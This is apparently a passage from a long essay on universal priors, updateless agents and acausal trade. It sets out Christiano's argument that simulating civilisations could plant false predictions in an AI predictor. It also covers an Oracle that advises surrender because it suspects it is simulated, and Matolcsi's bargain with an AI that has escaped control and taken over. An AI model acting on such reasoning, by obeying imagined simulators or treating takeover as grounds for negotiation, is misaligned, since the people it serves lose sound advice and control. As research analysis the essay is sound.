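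This is an inference from how updateless agents choose, since the debate that Sterkenburg describes is about prediction. But it is supported by Sterkenburg's point that universal priors are provably reliable because they include every computable hypothesis, and that it is unclear what the preference for simple hypotheses adds. Mixing hypotheses with any computable positive weights generates the same set of priors. A predictor therefore doesn't need to be strict about the weights, but an updateless agent needs them to work out the terms on which it will trade. Demski makes a related point in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, that choosing a prior for updateless decision theory requires a standard other than accuracy.

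The choice of machine affects some deals more than others. In the counterfactual mugging, the heads and tails worlds have the same laws and the same history up to the toss. Suppose that nearly all the weight of both worlds comes from one hypothesis, which describes their shared laws and treats the coin as fair. Changing the machine may make that hypothesis much more or less probable, but it affects both worlds equally, so the odds stay close to even. The choice matters most for partners whose worlds have different laws, because the weights of those worlds come from different hypotheses, which a change of machine can affect unequally. It would probably take a contrived machine to change an agent's decision to pay Omega, but two ordinary machines could lead to different decisions about a partner with unfamiliar physics.

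Demski's Eventual Learning would remove the disagreement about the terms of the trade, but only because the trade would end once the agent updated on the observation that rules out B's world.

### When the machine decides what an agent does

A bad choice of machine can permanently affect an agent that acts as well as predicts, even if the agent updates. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, has a universal prior over computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no equivalent of the invariance theorem, so the choice of machine can change its behaviour completely.

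The main example is a "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any policy that a program can carry out, such as handing over money to anyone who asks. The prior gives a large weight to an environment, called hell, that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward forever after the first deviation. Rewards are scaled so that an agent's total value lies between 0 and 1.

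In Leike and Hutter's construction, hell gets a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary universal mixture of environments gets ε/2, for a small ε. If ε is 0.01, the relative weights are about 99% and 1%. While the agent obeys, hell and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change these percentages. If it deviates, it gets nothing in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. It therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying.

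The agent never tests the hypothesis that there is a hell, or that a God rewards people after death for not eating apples. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy, but this doesn't help with actions it never takes.

For an agent with a limited lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" under which every policy is equally good. Each program for their machine starts with a random string that scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Since all scramblings are equally likely, the expected reward doesn't depend on what the agent does. An updateless agent with this prior would have no reason to make or refuse a trade.

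Requiring only Pareto optimality does not help either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no alternative does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this condition when the environments include all the computable ones. For any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival when their actions first differ. The Lizards are one such environment, and the reference machine determines how much weight each of the others gets.

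One remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding a method such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. An agent that deviates from the dogmatic policy even once and isn't punished has refuted the hypothesis that any deviation leads to hell. But some dangers are real, and Leike and Hutter warn that one exploring agent would take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploration also can't help A work out how much a merely possible partner B should count, because A can't visit B's world and no experiment changes that world's prior weight.

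### The search for a natural machine

If no evidence can correct the choice of machine, there may still be a reason to prefer one from the start. Someone who can't decide between U and V could average the two priors, but they would then have to choose how much weight to give each machine. With equal weights, the odds of B's world to A's are about 31 to 1. Each world gets most of its probability from the machine on which its program is shorter, so the comparison is roughly between 100 bits for B's world and 105 for A's. If V gets 99.9% of the weight, the odds become about 1 to 31.

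Müller tried to derive those weights. The machine that prints the million coin tosses can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. This suggests that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. He therefore imagined a random walk in which a machine turns into one machine after another as it reads random bits. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares could serve as the weights. Natural machines would presumably get larger shares than contrived ones.

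The walk never settles into long-run shares that could be used as weights. Müller constructs an endless series of universal machines, each of which turns into the next with a probability that quickly approaches one, so a walk that enters the series may never come back. The method works for some restricted sets of machines, but it doesn't single out one set, because renaming all the outputs of a working set in some computable way gives another set that works.

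Renaming matters because there are always different ways to encode the same thing. Müller's example is a box of gas, which we could describe by listing either the positions of the particles first or their velocities first. In a more extreme case, we could swap the strings that describe A's world and B's world on every machine in a set. The pattern of which machines can imitate which would stay the same, but the odds of B's world to A's would be inverted, so we can't use the pattern to determine which odds are right. Müller concludes that any other attempt to remove the dependence on machines will face the same ambiguity.

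A more modest proposal is to accept a machine only if it and a trusted reference machine can imitate each other with short interpreters. Leike and Hutter point out that one then has to choose the trusted machine. The test might also be too lenient. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run ordinary programs after reading seven bits. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the dogmatic policy, which takes few bits if the policy is simple. The two interpreters together could be no longer than three bits if the test is to guarantee that A and B always have a price they both accept.

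### Charging for computing time

The universal prior ignores how long a program runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior also takes running time into account, and *The New AI* describes it as being based on the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a version in which a program of n bits that takes t steps gets a weight of

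2⁻ⁿ / t.

Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

Suppose that on U, the program for A's world takes 2⁵⁰ steps and the program for B's takes 2⁶⁰, which is 1,024 times as many. Under a speed prior, the extra steps cancel the advantage B's world gets from its shorter program. The odds fall from 1,024:1 to even, and A and B can now swap one unit for one. If B's program took 2⁷⁰ steps, the odds would be 1:1,024. A speed prior can therefore add a partner that was too probable for a fixed deal, as well as exclude one whose world takes too long to compute.

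The partners that lose most live in worlds with short laws and very long histories, such as those where intelligent life appears only after an enormous number of failed starts. Filan and colleagues prove that the outputs no program can produce within t steps have a combined weight of at most 1/t. In the example, A's world has a weight of at least 2⁻¹⁶⁰. Worlds that take more than 2²⁰⁰ steps have a combined weight of at most 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is less than a trillionth of the weight of A's world. A might reasonably decide that it isn't worth working out what any of the agents in those worlds want.

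A speed prior would also penalise partners who predict A by brute force. If B simulates the whole of A's world, using a thousand steps for each step of that world, B's world takes at least a thousand times as long to run as A's, a penalty of about ten bits. A partner who can predict A by a short argument avoids this penalty, so the prior gives more weight to partners who reason well than to those who only have large computers.

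Some priors give certain possible partners no weight. Schmidhuber's original version, set out in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, assigns zero probability to phases of computation that would use infinite resources. Even the ordinary universal prior excludes worlds that no program can produce. *Probabilities are not the right concept* questions this exclusion with an example from Dai, in which trustworthy and benevolent aliens report that they have a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. A prior limited to computable worlds has to give this report a probability of zero, whatever reference machine it uses.

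The speed prior still depends on the machine, perhaps more than the universal prior does. Filan and colleagues assume that one universal machine can simulate another with at most a polynomial increase in running time. Suppose V needs the square of the number of steps U needs, with programs of the same length. A's world then takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps on V, and B's takes 2¹²⁰. B's disadvantage in running time grows from 10 bits to 20, and its odds fall from even to 1 to 1,024. This effect grows with the running time, so no fixed constant limits it.

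The odds also depend on the exact definition of the prior. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's version gives a program of length n and running time t a weight of 2⁻²ⁿ/t, which counts its length twice. With the original running times on U, the advantage from B's shorter program is therefore 20 bits instead of 10, and the odds are roughly 1,000 to 1 in favour of B's world, whereas the other version makes them even.

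Speed priors have the advantage of being computable, though not in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues show that their version makes only a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence computable in polynomial time. But it must fail on some computable sequence that takes longer to generate, by Putnam's argument. Replacing the universal prior with a speed prior therefore means choosing one side of Neth's dilemma, giving up guaranteed convergence in exchange for computability.

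### Choosing a machine as a matter of taste

In a mailing-list discussion, *relevance of the real measure* (2001), Dai asked why it mattered whether the true weights of possible universes came from the speed prior or from a broader one. An agent could care only about a universe with a weight of zero, and then the true weights would not affect its actions.

*What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* considers two ways to understand prior weights. The weights might measure how real each world is, but then it seems arbitrary which worlds are more real. Or all possible worlds might be real, with the weights measuring how much the agent cares about each. On that view, an agent that uses U cares about B's world 1,024 times as much as about its own. This is a preference rather than a mistake, and an agent that uses V has different preferences.

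This would make the terms of a deal no more arbitrary than any other preference. But few people would recognise a programming language as a statement of what they care about. Someone who chose U because its manual was clearer would have committed an updateless agent to giving all ten of its units to B. On this view, tampering with the machine by adding a short command that prints a partner's world would change the agent's values rather than mislead it about what is likely to exist.

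## Possible agents who try to influence the universal prior

Tampering with an agent's reference machine requires access to the agent's designer. In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that agents in other possible worlds could influence the universal prior's predictions without that access. The prior contains every program, including programs that generate worlds with agents in them, so the behaviour of those agents helps determine its predictions. Researchers call the prior "malign" if agents with their own goals control a large share of its predictions.

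### From a short program to a false prediction

In the earlier examples, a program's output was a whole world. Christiano instead considers someone who uses the prior to predict a stream of observations, such as the bits from a camera. Only programs whose output begins with the bits seen so far still count, and the next bit each one outputs is its prediction. A program may generate an entire universe internally, but it must also specify which part of that universe to output.

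*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) restates the argument with rough numbers. Since the universal prior ignores running time, a short program that runs a universe for billions of years can have a large weight. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The shortest programs for it take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu guesses that another 8 bytes could describe a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and that 2 more could describe a rule for reading one cell at intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, though Xu thinks it could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000.

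Agents who evolved in such a universe would probably spread until they controlled much of it. They might discover that a short program describes their physics, and infer that their behaviour affects the universal prior. If they cared about other worlds, they could look for someone there who was about to use the prior to make an important decision. They would simulate that person's world and copy the bits the person had observed to wherever a simple program was likely to read them, then write a false bit at the moment of the decision.

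Suppose that the simplest honest program takes 200 bits to generate our universe and k more to find the camera in it. The influencers' universe also takes 200 bits, and c more specify the place where they write. Only a fraction 2⁻ˢ of such civilisations make the attempt, and those that do divide their effort equally among 2ᵐ streams. The influencers outweigh the honest program if

c + s + m < k.

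For example, let k be 300, c 250, s 10 and m 30. The influencers then have an advantage of 10 bits, or odds of 1,024 to 1. Since both sides have predicted every observation correctly so far, the evidence hasn't changed these odds. If the camera's next bit will be 0 but the influencers write 1, the person gives 1 a probability of about 99.9%.

### Steering a prediction and making a trade

Nobody inside a universe can shorten the program that generates it, so agents who try to influence the prior can't raise their own world's weight in it. They can only choose which stream of observations that weight supports. This works on an updateful agent because the agent discards every program that doesn't match what it has seen, which gives the remaining programs a larger share of the weight.

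An updateless agent considering a trade compares worlds by their original weights. In the two-agent deal, B needs enough weight in the prior and the ability to predict A. It gains nothing by copying A's observations, and it doesn't need a place to write. On machine U in the previous section, B's world was 1,024 times as probable as A's, and no broadcast by B would change that.

Christiano's argument therefore supports the claim that possible agents can influence predictions, but not the claim that they can increase their weight as trade partners. Only its first steps matter for trade. If short programs generate universes full of agents, an updateless agent with a universal prior has many possible partners, some of them in worlds more probable than its own.

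Possible trade partners can keep their hold on an agent much longer than agents who influence the universal prior can. Influencers lose theirs once the agent sees that their program made a false prediction. In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, Cole Wyeth (2025) describes an updateless agent as making endless sacrifices for universes that its designers know are not their own, because evidence never reduces the influence of its prior. Wyeth calls updateless decision theory "malign in about the same sense as the Solomonoff prior". The Lizards of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* had this kind of hold on an agent without imitating anything on Earth. However, a trade has to benefit the agent by its own prior, whereas influencers may give the agent nothing in return for steering its predictions.

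Influence over an agent's beliefs is easy to confuse with acausal trade when the influencers offer rewards. An updateful agent might conclude that it is probably in a simulation whose owners will reward it for obeying them. A commenter described this to Wyeth as an acausal trade on bad terms. Wyeth replied that a causal decision theorist gives resources only to the universe it believes it is in, and that experience should correct a mistaken belief. The commenter answered that the correction may come too late if the agent has already handed over power. That danger is serious, but it comes from a false belief about where the agent is, and an updateless agent doesn't need that belief to trade.

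### The cost of finding one camera

Wyeth originally rejected the argument because the influencers also have to find the camera, which seemed to put k on both sides of the inequality. Christiano answers that a camera used for important decisions is no easier to locate than any other spot on Earth, but it matters more. Influencers can therefore search their simulations for important decisions instead of describing the camera's position from scratch. If one stream in a quadrillion is important, ignoring the others saves them about 50 bits.

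Xu adds that the influencers can ignore anyone whose reference machine makes the influencers' universe complicated. This lets them exploit the prior's dependence on the choice of machine. Perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a suitable machine, and one decision in a thousand is important, so concentrating on those cases saves 30 to 40 bits.

But an honest program could use importance as a shortcut as well. It could search possible universes for streams that matter to somebody's decision and reproduce one faithfully, without waiting for a civilisation to evolve and do the same thing. The author of a 2021 response to Christiano gave these estimates of the costs:

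| What the program has to specify or rely on | Estimated bits |
|---|---|
| Agents with goals emerge | 18 |
| The output hasn't started before they emerge | 18 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 |
| They decide to imitate important streams | 15 |
| They later decide to deviate | 5 |
| Total for the influencers | 96 |
| An honest program that searches for important streams directly | 30 |

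On these figures, the honest program has 2⁶⁶ times the influencers' weight, but the figures are very uncertain. The critic's range for the honest program alone was 18 to 100 bits. During the discussion, the critic also lowered the estimate for controlling the output from 40 bits to 25, which still left the honest program 51 bits ahead. Christiano noted that the two decisions in the table add up to 20 bits, which means that only about one civilisation in a million would try. He found this surprisingly low, but not indefensible.

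He disagreed mainly about the last row. He thought it takes many bits to define an important decision, and fewer to define a conspicuous physical pattern that a civilisation could produce on purpose. A program that searched for the pattern would then be shorter than one that searched for important decisions. Neither side could measure these lengths, so the exchange mainly shows which estimates the argument depends on.

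Another objection, from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), is that a hidden agenda lowers a hypothesis's prior probability by making it longer, and would probably make its predictions worse too. Xu answers a similar objection by arguing that nobody has to write the deception into the program, which contains only some physics and a rule for reading the output. The agents work out the strategy for themselves. The length objection is more convincing for the system that the 2025 paper proposes. Its theories consist of causal variables with few direct links between them, so they probably leave less room for a civilisation to evolve than arbitrary programs do.

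### Writing to an output that nobody inside can see

The 2021 response also argued that the influencers can't know where to write. We can picture a program as a simple computer that simulates a universe on its work tapes and has a separate output tape. The universe's inhabitants live on the work tapes and can't observe the output tape, because nothing written there affects them.

With two work tapes, an input tape, two symbols and ten internal states, the machine can be in 80 situations. In each it might write 0, write 1 or write nothing, so there are 3⁸⁰ possible output rules, and guessing the right one at random carries a penalty of about 127 bits. The inhabitants' intelligence doesn't help, because they have almost no evidence about which rule applies. The critic also thought the inhabitants had no reason to expect a conspicuous place in their universe to be connected to the output.

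Christiano replied that none of those 3⁸⁰ rules reads a camera. A program that does so needs many extra instructions, so the honest program is rare too. The outcome depends on whether, among programs with extra instructions, those that read this particular camera outweigh those that read something a civilisation can control. The influencers could use the highest-energy events in their universe, giant clumps of matter and a quadrillion cameras all at once.

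He also explained why a wrong guess would do the influencers little harm. Suppose the person has observed 0100110 and the influencers want the next prediction to be 1, so they write 01001101. A program that reads their signals the wrong way round outputs 10110010. Its first bit doesn't match the first observation, so the person has already discarded that program. Any program that copies the message correctly will predict a 1.

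This deals with the worry that the influencers can't tell a 0 from a 1 on the output tape, but it doesn't show that c is small, because they must also find an output that starts after they have evolved. The honest program has a similar problem, since it must start reading when the camera is switched on. A program could wait for a signal that would never occur naturally. Xu points out that some very large numbers have short descriptions, so a late starting time could take few bits to specify. But Demski suggested to Wyeth that the times at which a civilisation runs its simulations might be too complicated to specify.

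### Predicting someone who uses an uncomputable prior

A further objection, from 2024, is that the influencers can affect the universal prior but can't predict its users. The prior is uncomputable and the influencers live in a computable universe, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate someone who uses an approximation, but a practical approximation would favour fast programs, as the speed prior does. It would give hardly any weight to the influencers' program, which is extremely slow because it has to run a universe until life evolves and starts simulating other universes.

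Simulating the approximation is also difficult, because it might run the influencers' own program. They would then be simulating a predictor that simulates them, with each layer slower than the one outside it. They might not see which of their actions the predictor had read until long after they had taken that action.

One reply was that the influencers don't need to compute everything the predictor does. An expert advising a government can guess which of ten advisers the government will trust, and exploit this, without simulating the government. The objector answered that leaving out something small can make a theory badly wrong. For instance, a theory of the air flow around a wing gets the large-scale result wrong if it leaves out a very thin layer next to the wing's surface. The defender agreed that the argument would fail if the influencers' approximations caused such errors, but thought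 they probably wouldn't. Chess programs, for example, play well even if they model their opponent's later moves crudely.

Christiano had worked on one way to avoid the paradox, a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. It answers randomly when no definite answer would be consistent. Another participant thought that any message sent through such a system might be noise. The reply was that narrowing 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions to 2 consistent ones still conveys 99 bits. Nobody in the discussion offered a formal model of the whole situation, so it is unclear how much influence would remain.

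The objection also affects trade. If A chooses its policy with an uncomputable prior, a computable B can't simply run A's reasoning to see whether A will keep its side of the deal.

One reviewer of the argument, however, thought that replacing the universal prior with a speed prior or a neural network might not remove the influencers. On this view, the danger arises with any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations of its own observations, because "somebody is simulating me" explains why it observes the world from its particular place.

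### Saving the error for an important decision

The guaranteed limit on the universal prior's extra prediction loss doesn't rule out manipulation in the long run. In the example, the honest program takes 500 bits, so the limit is 500 bits. Giving a 99.9% probability to a false bit adds only about 10 bits of loss, so the limit allows around 50 such errors. Influencers can predict correctly the rest of the time and make these errors only where they affect decisions they care about.

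The guarantee also assumes that some program generates the observations. If the predictor's forecasts affect what happens next, the world contains an uncomputable predictor, and there may be no program that generates the observations. Forecasts normally do have such effects when someone uses the prior to make decisions.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes a reply from Dai that describes how simulators could make false predictions without losing their weight. Suppose the predictor's world, Predictoria, and the simulators' world, Adversaria, have the same physics. Adversaria runs a trillion physical copies of Predictoria. Each copy has roughly the same weight as the original, because a program needs about as many bits to locate it as to locate the original planet. The simulators interfere in some copies, then shut them down and restart them from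 a copy in which they have not interfered. However long the predictor goes without seeing an intervention, many copies still match its history.

Wyeth accepts that this could affect Predictoria for many years, but expects the effect to fade. A program has to specify when Adversaria intervenes, and n-bit descriptions can pick out at most 2ⁿ moments. As time passes, moments with short descriptions become rarer, and Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation where somebody intervenes.

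### Influencers who pool their efforts

Different civilisations will want different things, so their efforts might cancel out. Xu replies that one simple universe could have most of the influence over any particular decision. Even if a hundred universes had equal influence, each could act with 1% probability and expect to get a hundredth of the resources, losing less than 7 bits.

Christiano expects the influencers to cooperate more directly. They could agree early in their history not to waste resources competing, and use their combined influence to promote compromise values. He acknowledges that this is a minority view of how well agents in different worlds can coordinate. If he is right, anyone who uses the universal prior faces a coalition instead of rivals, and can't rely on disagreement among the influencers for protection.

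The coalition would resemble the pre-existence deal in which Armstrong's souls maximise a joint function. Each member would need a weight, and a civilisation whose universe has a short program could demand a larger one because it brings more influence. The reference machine determines which universes have short programs, so a person using machine U might face a coalition with quite different values than a person using machine V would.

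### The argument without Solomonoff's prior

David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, claims that the argument does not essentially depend on the universal prior. In his story, humans ask an Oracle, an AI that makes honest predictions, whether their President would, ten years later, approve of going to war with some aliens or of giving in to their demands. On ordinary evidence, war looks better. But the Oracle reasons that many civilisations would run simulations of Oracles at such moments, since these need little compute, so it is probably in one. It also thinks the simulators are more likely to share the aliens' values than the humans'. Such simulators would show it an approving President if it recommended giving in, so it predicts approval for that choice, and the humans surrender territory.

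The prediction may be reasonable from the Oracle's position but useless to the humans. A poor farmer on the border can argue that nobody who wanted to influence an Oracle would bother to simulate a farmer in detail. The Oracle can't use that argument, because a simulation of the Oracle alone would look the same to it as the real world.

Matolcsi thinks the larger mistake was to ask for a probability instead of an expected value. Suppose there are a thousand simulated decisions for every real one, but the real one controls a billion times as many resources as each simulated one. The Oracle assigns only about a 0.1% chance to being in the real world, but when decisions are weighted by resources, the real one counts a million times as much as all the simulated ones together. A decision maker who used these weights would mostly act as if the world were real, unless the simulators offered rewards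 large enough to make up the difference. Those rewards would bring the case closer to a trade.

Christiano's story differs from this one in that it depends on how short the simulations' descriptions are, instead of how many simulations there are. The simulators might run only one simulation, but in a place that is very easy to specify within a simple universe. Matolcsi regards the two arguments as otherwise the same, and doubts that either matters in practice, at least in the medium term.

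### What changed Wyeth's mind

Wyeth used to think that if the universal prior gave substantial weight to a simulation, people should too, so it made little sense to call this an attack. He changed his mind in part because the universal prior doesn't assume that the predictor runs on a computer. Observations might have come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a robot's sensors. People already know that anything making predictions about their universe is part of it. The Adversaria hypothesis can specify much of this information in few bits, because Adversaria's inhabitants would care only about simulating decision makers. The universal prior might therefore give Adversaria more weight than people have reason to.

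Wyeth still sees many obstacles. Adversaria has to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, and have enough computing power for the simulations. Its inhabitants have to care a lot about other possible worlds and may need to coordinate with rival simulators. Predictoria has to be computable and able to reason about Adversaria. Even then, he doesn't expect Adversaria to start with a large advantage over other hypotheses, and it loses weight over time.

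Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. Any real robot would have to approximate the prior, and he leaves open whether the argument applies to the approximation. His April 2025 post is the most recent in *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list of writing on the subject that Demski last edited in February 2026.

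## An AI that has taken over and the humans who might have stopped it

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes a deal in which the partner who may not exist is a human civilisation. In one possible world, humans build a very capable AI that escapes their control and takes over. In another, they solve the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue what its makers want), and their descendants settle much of the reachable universe. Matolcsi proposes that the AI that has taken over spare Earth and its people. In return, the humans who kept control would devote ten planets to the goals of such an AI.

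Most of the post describes simulations in which the victorious humans would test how an AI behaves. Matolcsi regards this as equivalent to an acausal trade, and several commenters thought the trade was what mattered. The standard example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and values each one as much as the last, so ten planets are worth ten times as much to it as one.

### How many planets Earth costs

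Let p be the prior weight of the world in which humans keep control, and suppose that the AI takes over in all the rest. By this prior, a policy of sparing Earth costs the AI one planet with probability 1 − p and gains it ten with probability p. The deal suits the AI if

10p > 1 − p,

that is, if p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. For any other p, the AI needs more than (1 − p)/p planets in return for Earth, as the price formula for two possible agents implies.

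If p is 0.15, the AI needs about 5.7 planets, so ten would leave it with an expected gain of 0.65 planets. If p is 2⁻⁷⁵, it needs about 4 × 10²² planets. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe, move permanently out of reach, which implies about 15 billion reachable galaxies. If each has 100 billion stars, the AI would need about 25 planets for every star, which is probably more than the surviving humans would own.

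The humans' terms hardly depend on p as long as they have enough planets to trade. The least the AI would accept is (1 − p)/p planets if the humans win, which has probability p, so they give up 1 − p planets in expectation. In return, Earth survives if they lose, which has probability 1 − p. They therefore give up one expected planet for each expected Earth saved, which is a good deal for anyone who values Earth and its people more than an ordinary planet elsewhere. Matolcsi does, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed. He concedes that it is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who could fill the extra planets with happy people.

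The planet itself may be the smallest part of what the AI gives up by leaving people alive. An AI in a hurry might otherwise turn all of Earth into a factory for space probes, so sparing people could delay its expansion. Matolcsi would be surprised if the delay exceeded a year. On Ord's figure, a year's delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If alien civilisations are also expanding, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. The table shows what the surviving humans would have to give in return if both sides could reach equally large universes.

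| Prior weight of human success | Price of one planet | Price of a year's delay, without aliens | Price of a year's delay, with aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5.7 planets | 1 part in 900 million | 1 part in 18 million |
| One in a million | 1 million planets | 0.02% of everything they own | 1% of everything |
| One in a billion | 1 billion planets | 20% of everything | Ten times everything |
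| 2⁻⁷⁵ | 4 × 10²² planets | More than everything | More than everything |

At a probability of 0.15, a small group of people could compensate for the delay out of their own share. Matolcsi accepts that a probability of one in a billion would make the trade difficult. The commenter habryka described such deals as a multiplier on human success. Humans in worlds where they win can help humans in worlds where they lose, but the deals offer nothing if humans win nowhere.

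### Counting the branches in which humans win

The figure of 2⁻⁷⁵ comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had already written an essay against hopes of this kind. Soares uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch, and some branches have more weight than others. If humans are 75 even-odds coincidences away from winning, they win in one part in 2⁷⁵ of the branches that start from the present.

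Soares chose 75 as roughly the point at which the survivors couldn't trade all their matter for even one star for the losers. He later explained that it was not an estimate of humanity's chances. If the survivors traded in stellar matter, they could still obtain Earth's mass until the weight fell to about 2⁻⁹³, because the Sun has about 330,000 times the mass of Earth. But people on Earth also need sunlight, and long before p fell even to 2⁻⁷⁵, the AI would lose more from the delay than the survivors could offer.

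Soares points out that someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of winning need not believe that it wins in 20% of the branches. He guesses that the outcome is already heavily determined and that people don't know which way. Alignment might be easy enough that nearly every branch succeeds, or so hard that almost none do. If the AI has taken over, the second possibility is much more likely, and in that case hardly any branches contain surviving humans who could trade with it.

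Matolcsi asked why the count should start from the present instead of, say, 200 years ago. Soares agreed that an earlier start would help. Over 50 years, 75 small quantum differences could produce a very different population by changing which people are born. He thought a few years would probably not be enough. He added that survivors whose history split off recently would be nearly the same people as the victims and would care about them, but there would be very few such survivors. A much earlier split would leave more survivors, but they would have many other lost civilisations to rescue and less reason to favour this one.

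Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that a share as small as 2⁻⁷⁵ was hard to reconcile with working on AI safety at all. Whether Soares was born depended on small quantum differences. If his existence lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one in ten billion, a single such difference decades ago could change the share of winning branches by about that much, which is far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Greenblatt estimated that even an extra week of work by Soares, which could depend on whether he caught a cold, would lower the risk by about one in ten trillion. Matolcsi agreed and suggested that anyone who believed in 2⁻⁷⁵ should buy malaria nets instead.

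The argument is weaker than it looks, because the one-in-ten-billion figure is an average over different views of how hard alignment is. Safety work could be worthwhile because the outcome might be close, even if humans win in almost no branches when alignment is very hard. Greenblatt acknowledged this averaging. Soares replied that he is motivated by the worlds where his choices make a difference, and accepted that in some worlds he finds plausible, the share of winning branches is well above 2⁻⁷⁵.

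### Physical facts and logical facts

In a reply to Soares and Greenblatt, James Faville argued that the terms of this trade should depend on a number closer to 15%, not on 2⁻⁷⁵. Greenblatt had understood Soares to believe that an AI takeover was about 85% likely, which leaves 15% for human success. For simplicity, Faville treated this as a 15% chance that humans win in all the branches that start from the present and an 85% chance that they win in none.

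Faville divides the facts that determine the outcome into physical and logical ones. Physical facts describe a civilisation's history, down to the arrangement of its atoms. Logical facts include what mathematics and computer science imply about the sort of AI that a civilisation with that history would build. Predicting the outcome requires both kinds. Someone could know everything about today's laboratories, governments and researchers and still not know whether their methods will produce an AI that does what they want.

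In Faville's proposal, the trading AIs take into account all physical facts about humanity up to roughly the present, but leave open some of the logical facts that would reveal whether humans succeed. Faville compares these logical facts to a digit of π, which Omega can use in place of a coin.

We can reproduce both numbers from a single set of beliefs. Suppose that alignment is either easy, in which case humans win in nearly every branch, or hard, in which case they win in one part in 2⁷⁵. Give these possibilities probabilities of 0.15 and 0.85. If the AI leaves the question open, the weight of human success is

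0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 2⁻⁷⁵,

which is almost exactly 0.15. If it first works out that alignment is hard, only the 2⁻⁷⁵ remains. The table adds an earlier starting point, using a figure of one in a million that Matolcsi offered as an illustration.

| What the AI takes as given | Weight of human success | Price of Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Human history up to the present | 0.15 | 5.7 planets |
| Human history up to 40 years ago, and that alignment is hard | One in a million | 1 million planets |
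| Human history up to the present, and that alignment is hard | 2⁻⁷⁵ | 4 × 10²² planets |
| That it has taken over | 0 | No deal |

Soares and Faville could therefore agree about history, quantum mechanics and how likely alignment is to be hard, and still disagree about the price by a factor of nearly 10²², because they differ on which facts the AI should use before it assigns weights to worlds.

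The choice of prior also determines what kind of partner the humans are. By Soares's count, the survivors are real people in a very small share of branches, while by Faville's they may not exist anywhere. If alignment is hard in the way the example supposes, a world in which humans with this history nearly always succeed was never logically possible. The AI would then be giving up a planet for people who could not have existed, and all it would gain by assuming otherwise is its place in the bargain.

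As with the two agents whose priors disagreed, the AI gets a better rate if it seems to think its partner's world is improbable, provided the survivors can still hand over what it asks for. An AI that seemed to have settled how difficult alignment is could demand a million planets when 5.7 would have been enough.

### When an agent may leave a fact out

Greenblatt had already defended a similar deal as a kind of insurance. Suppose many civilisations are about to build powerful AI, and each gives itself the same chance of surviving. They could agree that those who succeed will spend a thousandth of their resources rescuing those who fail. Anyone who cared enough about not being killed would want to join.

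Soares objected that the more competent civilisations could think a little longer and discover that they were safe. He compared the less competent ones to a lifelong smoker with a tumour the size of a grapefruit who tries to join an insurance pool against cancer. The smoker argues that everyone would have wanted to join before they checked for tumours. The rest can reply that they don't smoke, so any help he got from them would be charity rather than insurance.

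Greenblatt replied that he would have wanted to join at the age of ten, before he started smoking. In his example, the inhabitants of every planet currently put their chance of a takeover at 50%, but could work out with further thought that it is either 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. They would all prefer to make the deal before doing that thinking. On this view, refusing to honor the deal after learning that one is safe is the same as refusing to pay Omega after learning how the coin landed. Armstrong's complaint that insurance against non-existence comes too late applies to inhabitants who have already done the thinking, but they would still honor the deal if they were updateless.

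Soares accepts that it can sometimes be worth making a decision without relying on a particular fact. An agent offered money to ignore a distant digit of π, for example, can compare the payment with the value of knowing the digit. But he thinks a civilisation's competence is too closely tied to its ability to reason to be ignored in the same way. A competent civilisation has good reason to be suspicious of an offer that is valid only if it doesn't think about the offer very well.

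Faville answers that the trader would be the aligned AI that humans build if they succeed, not present-day humans. Humans today can't predict distant agents well enough to make their own choices depend on what those agents do, and they can't rescue anybody. The aligned AI can reason well while leaving open whether its makers were competent, because their competence isn't part of how it thinks. Faville's condition is that core parts of an agent's reasoning must not determine the facts it leaves open.

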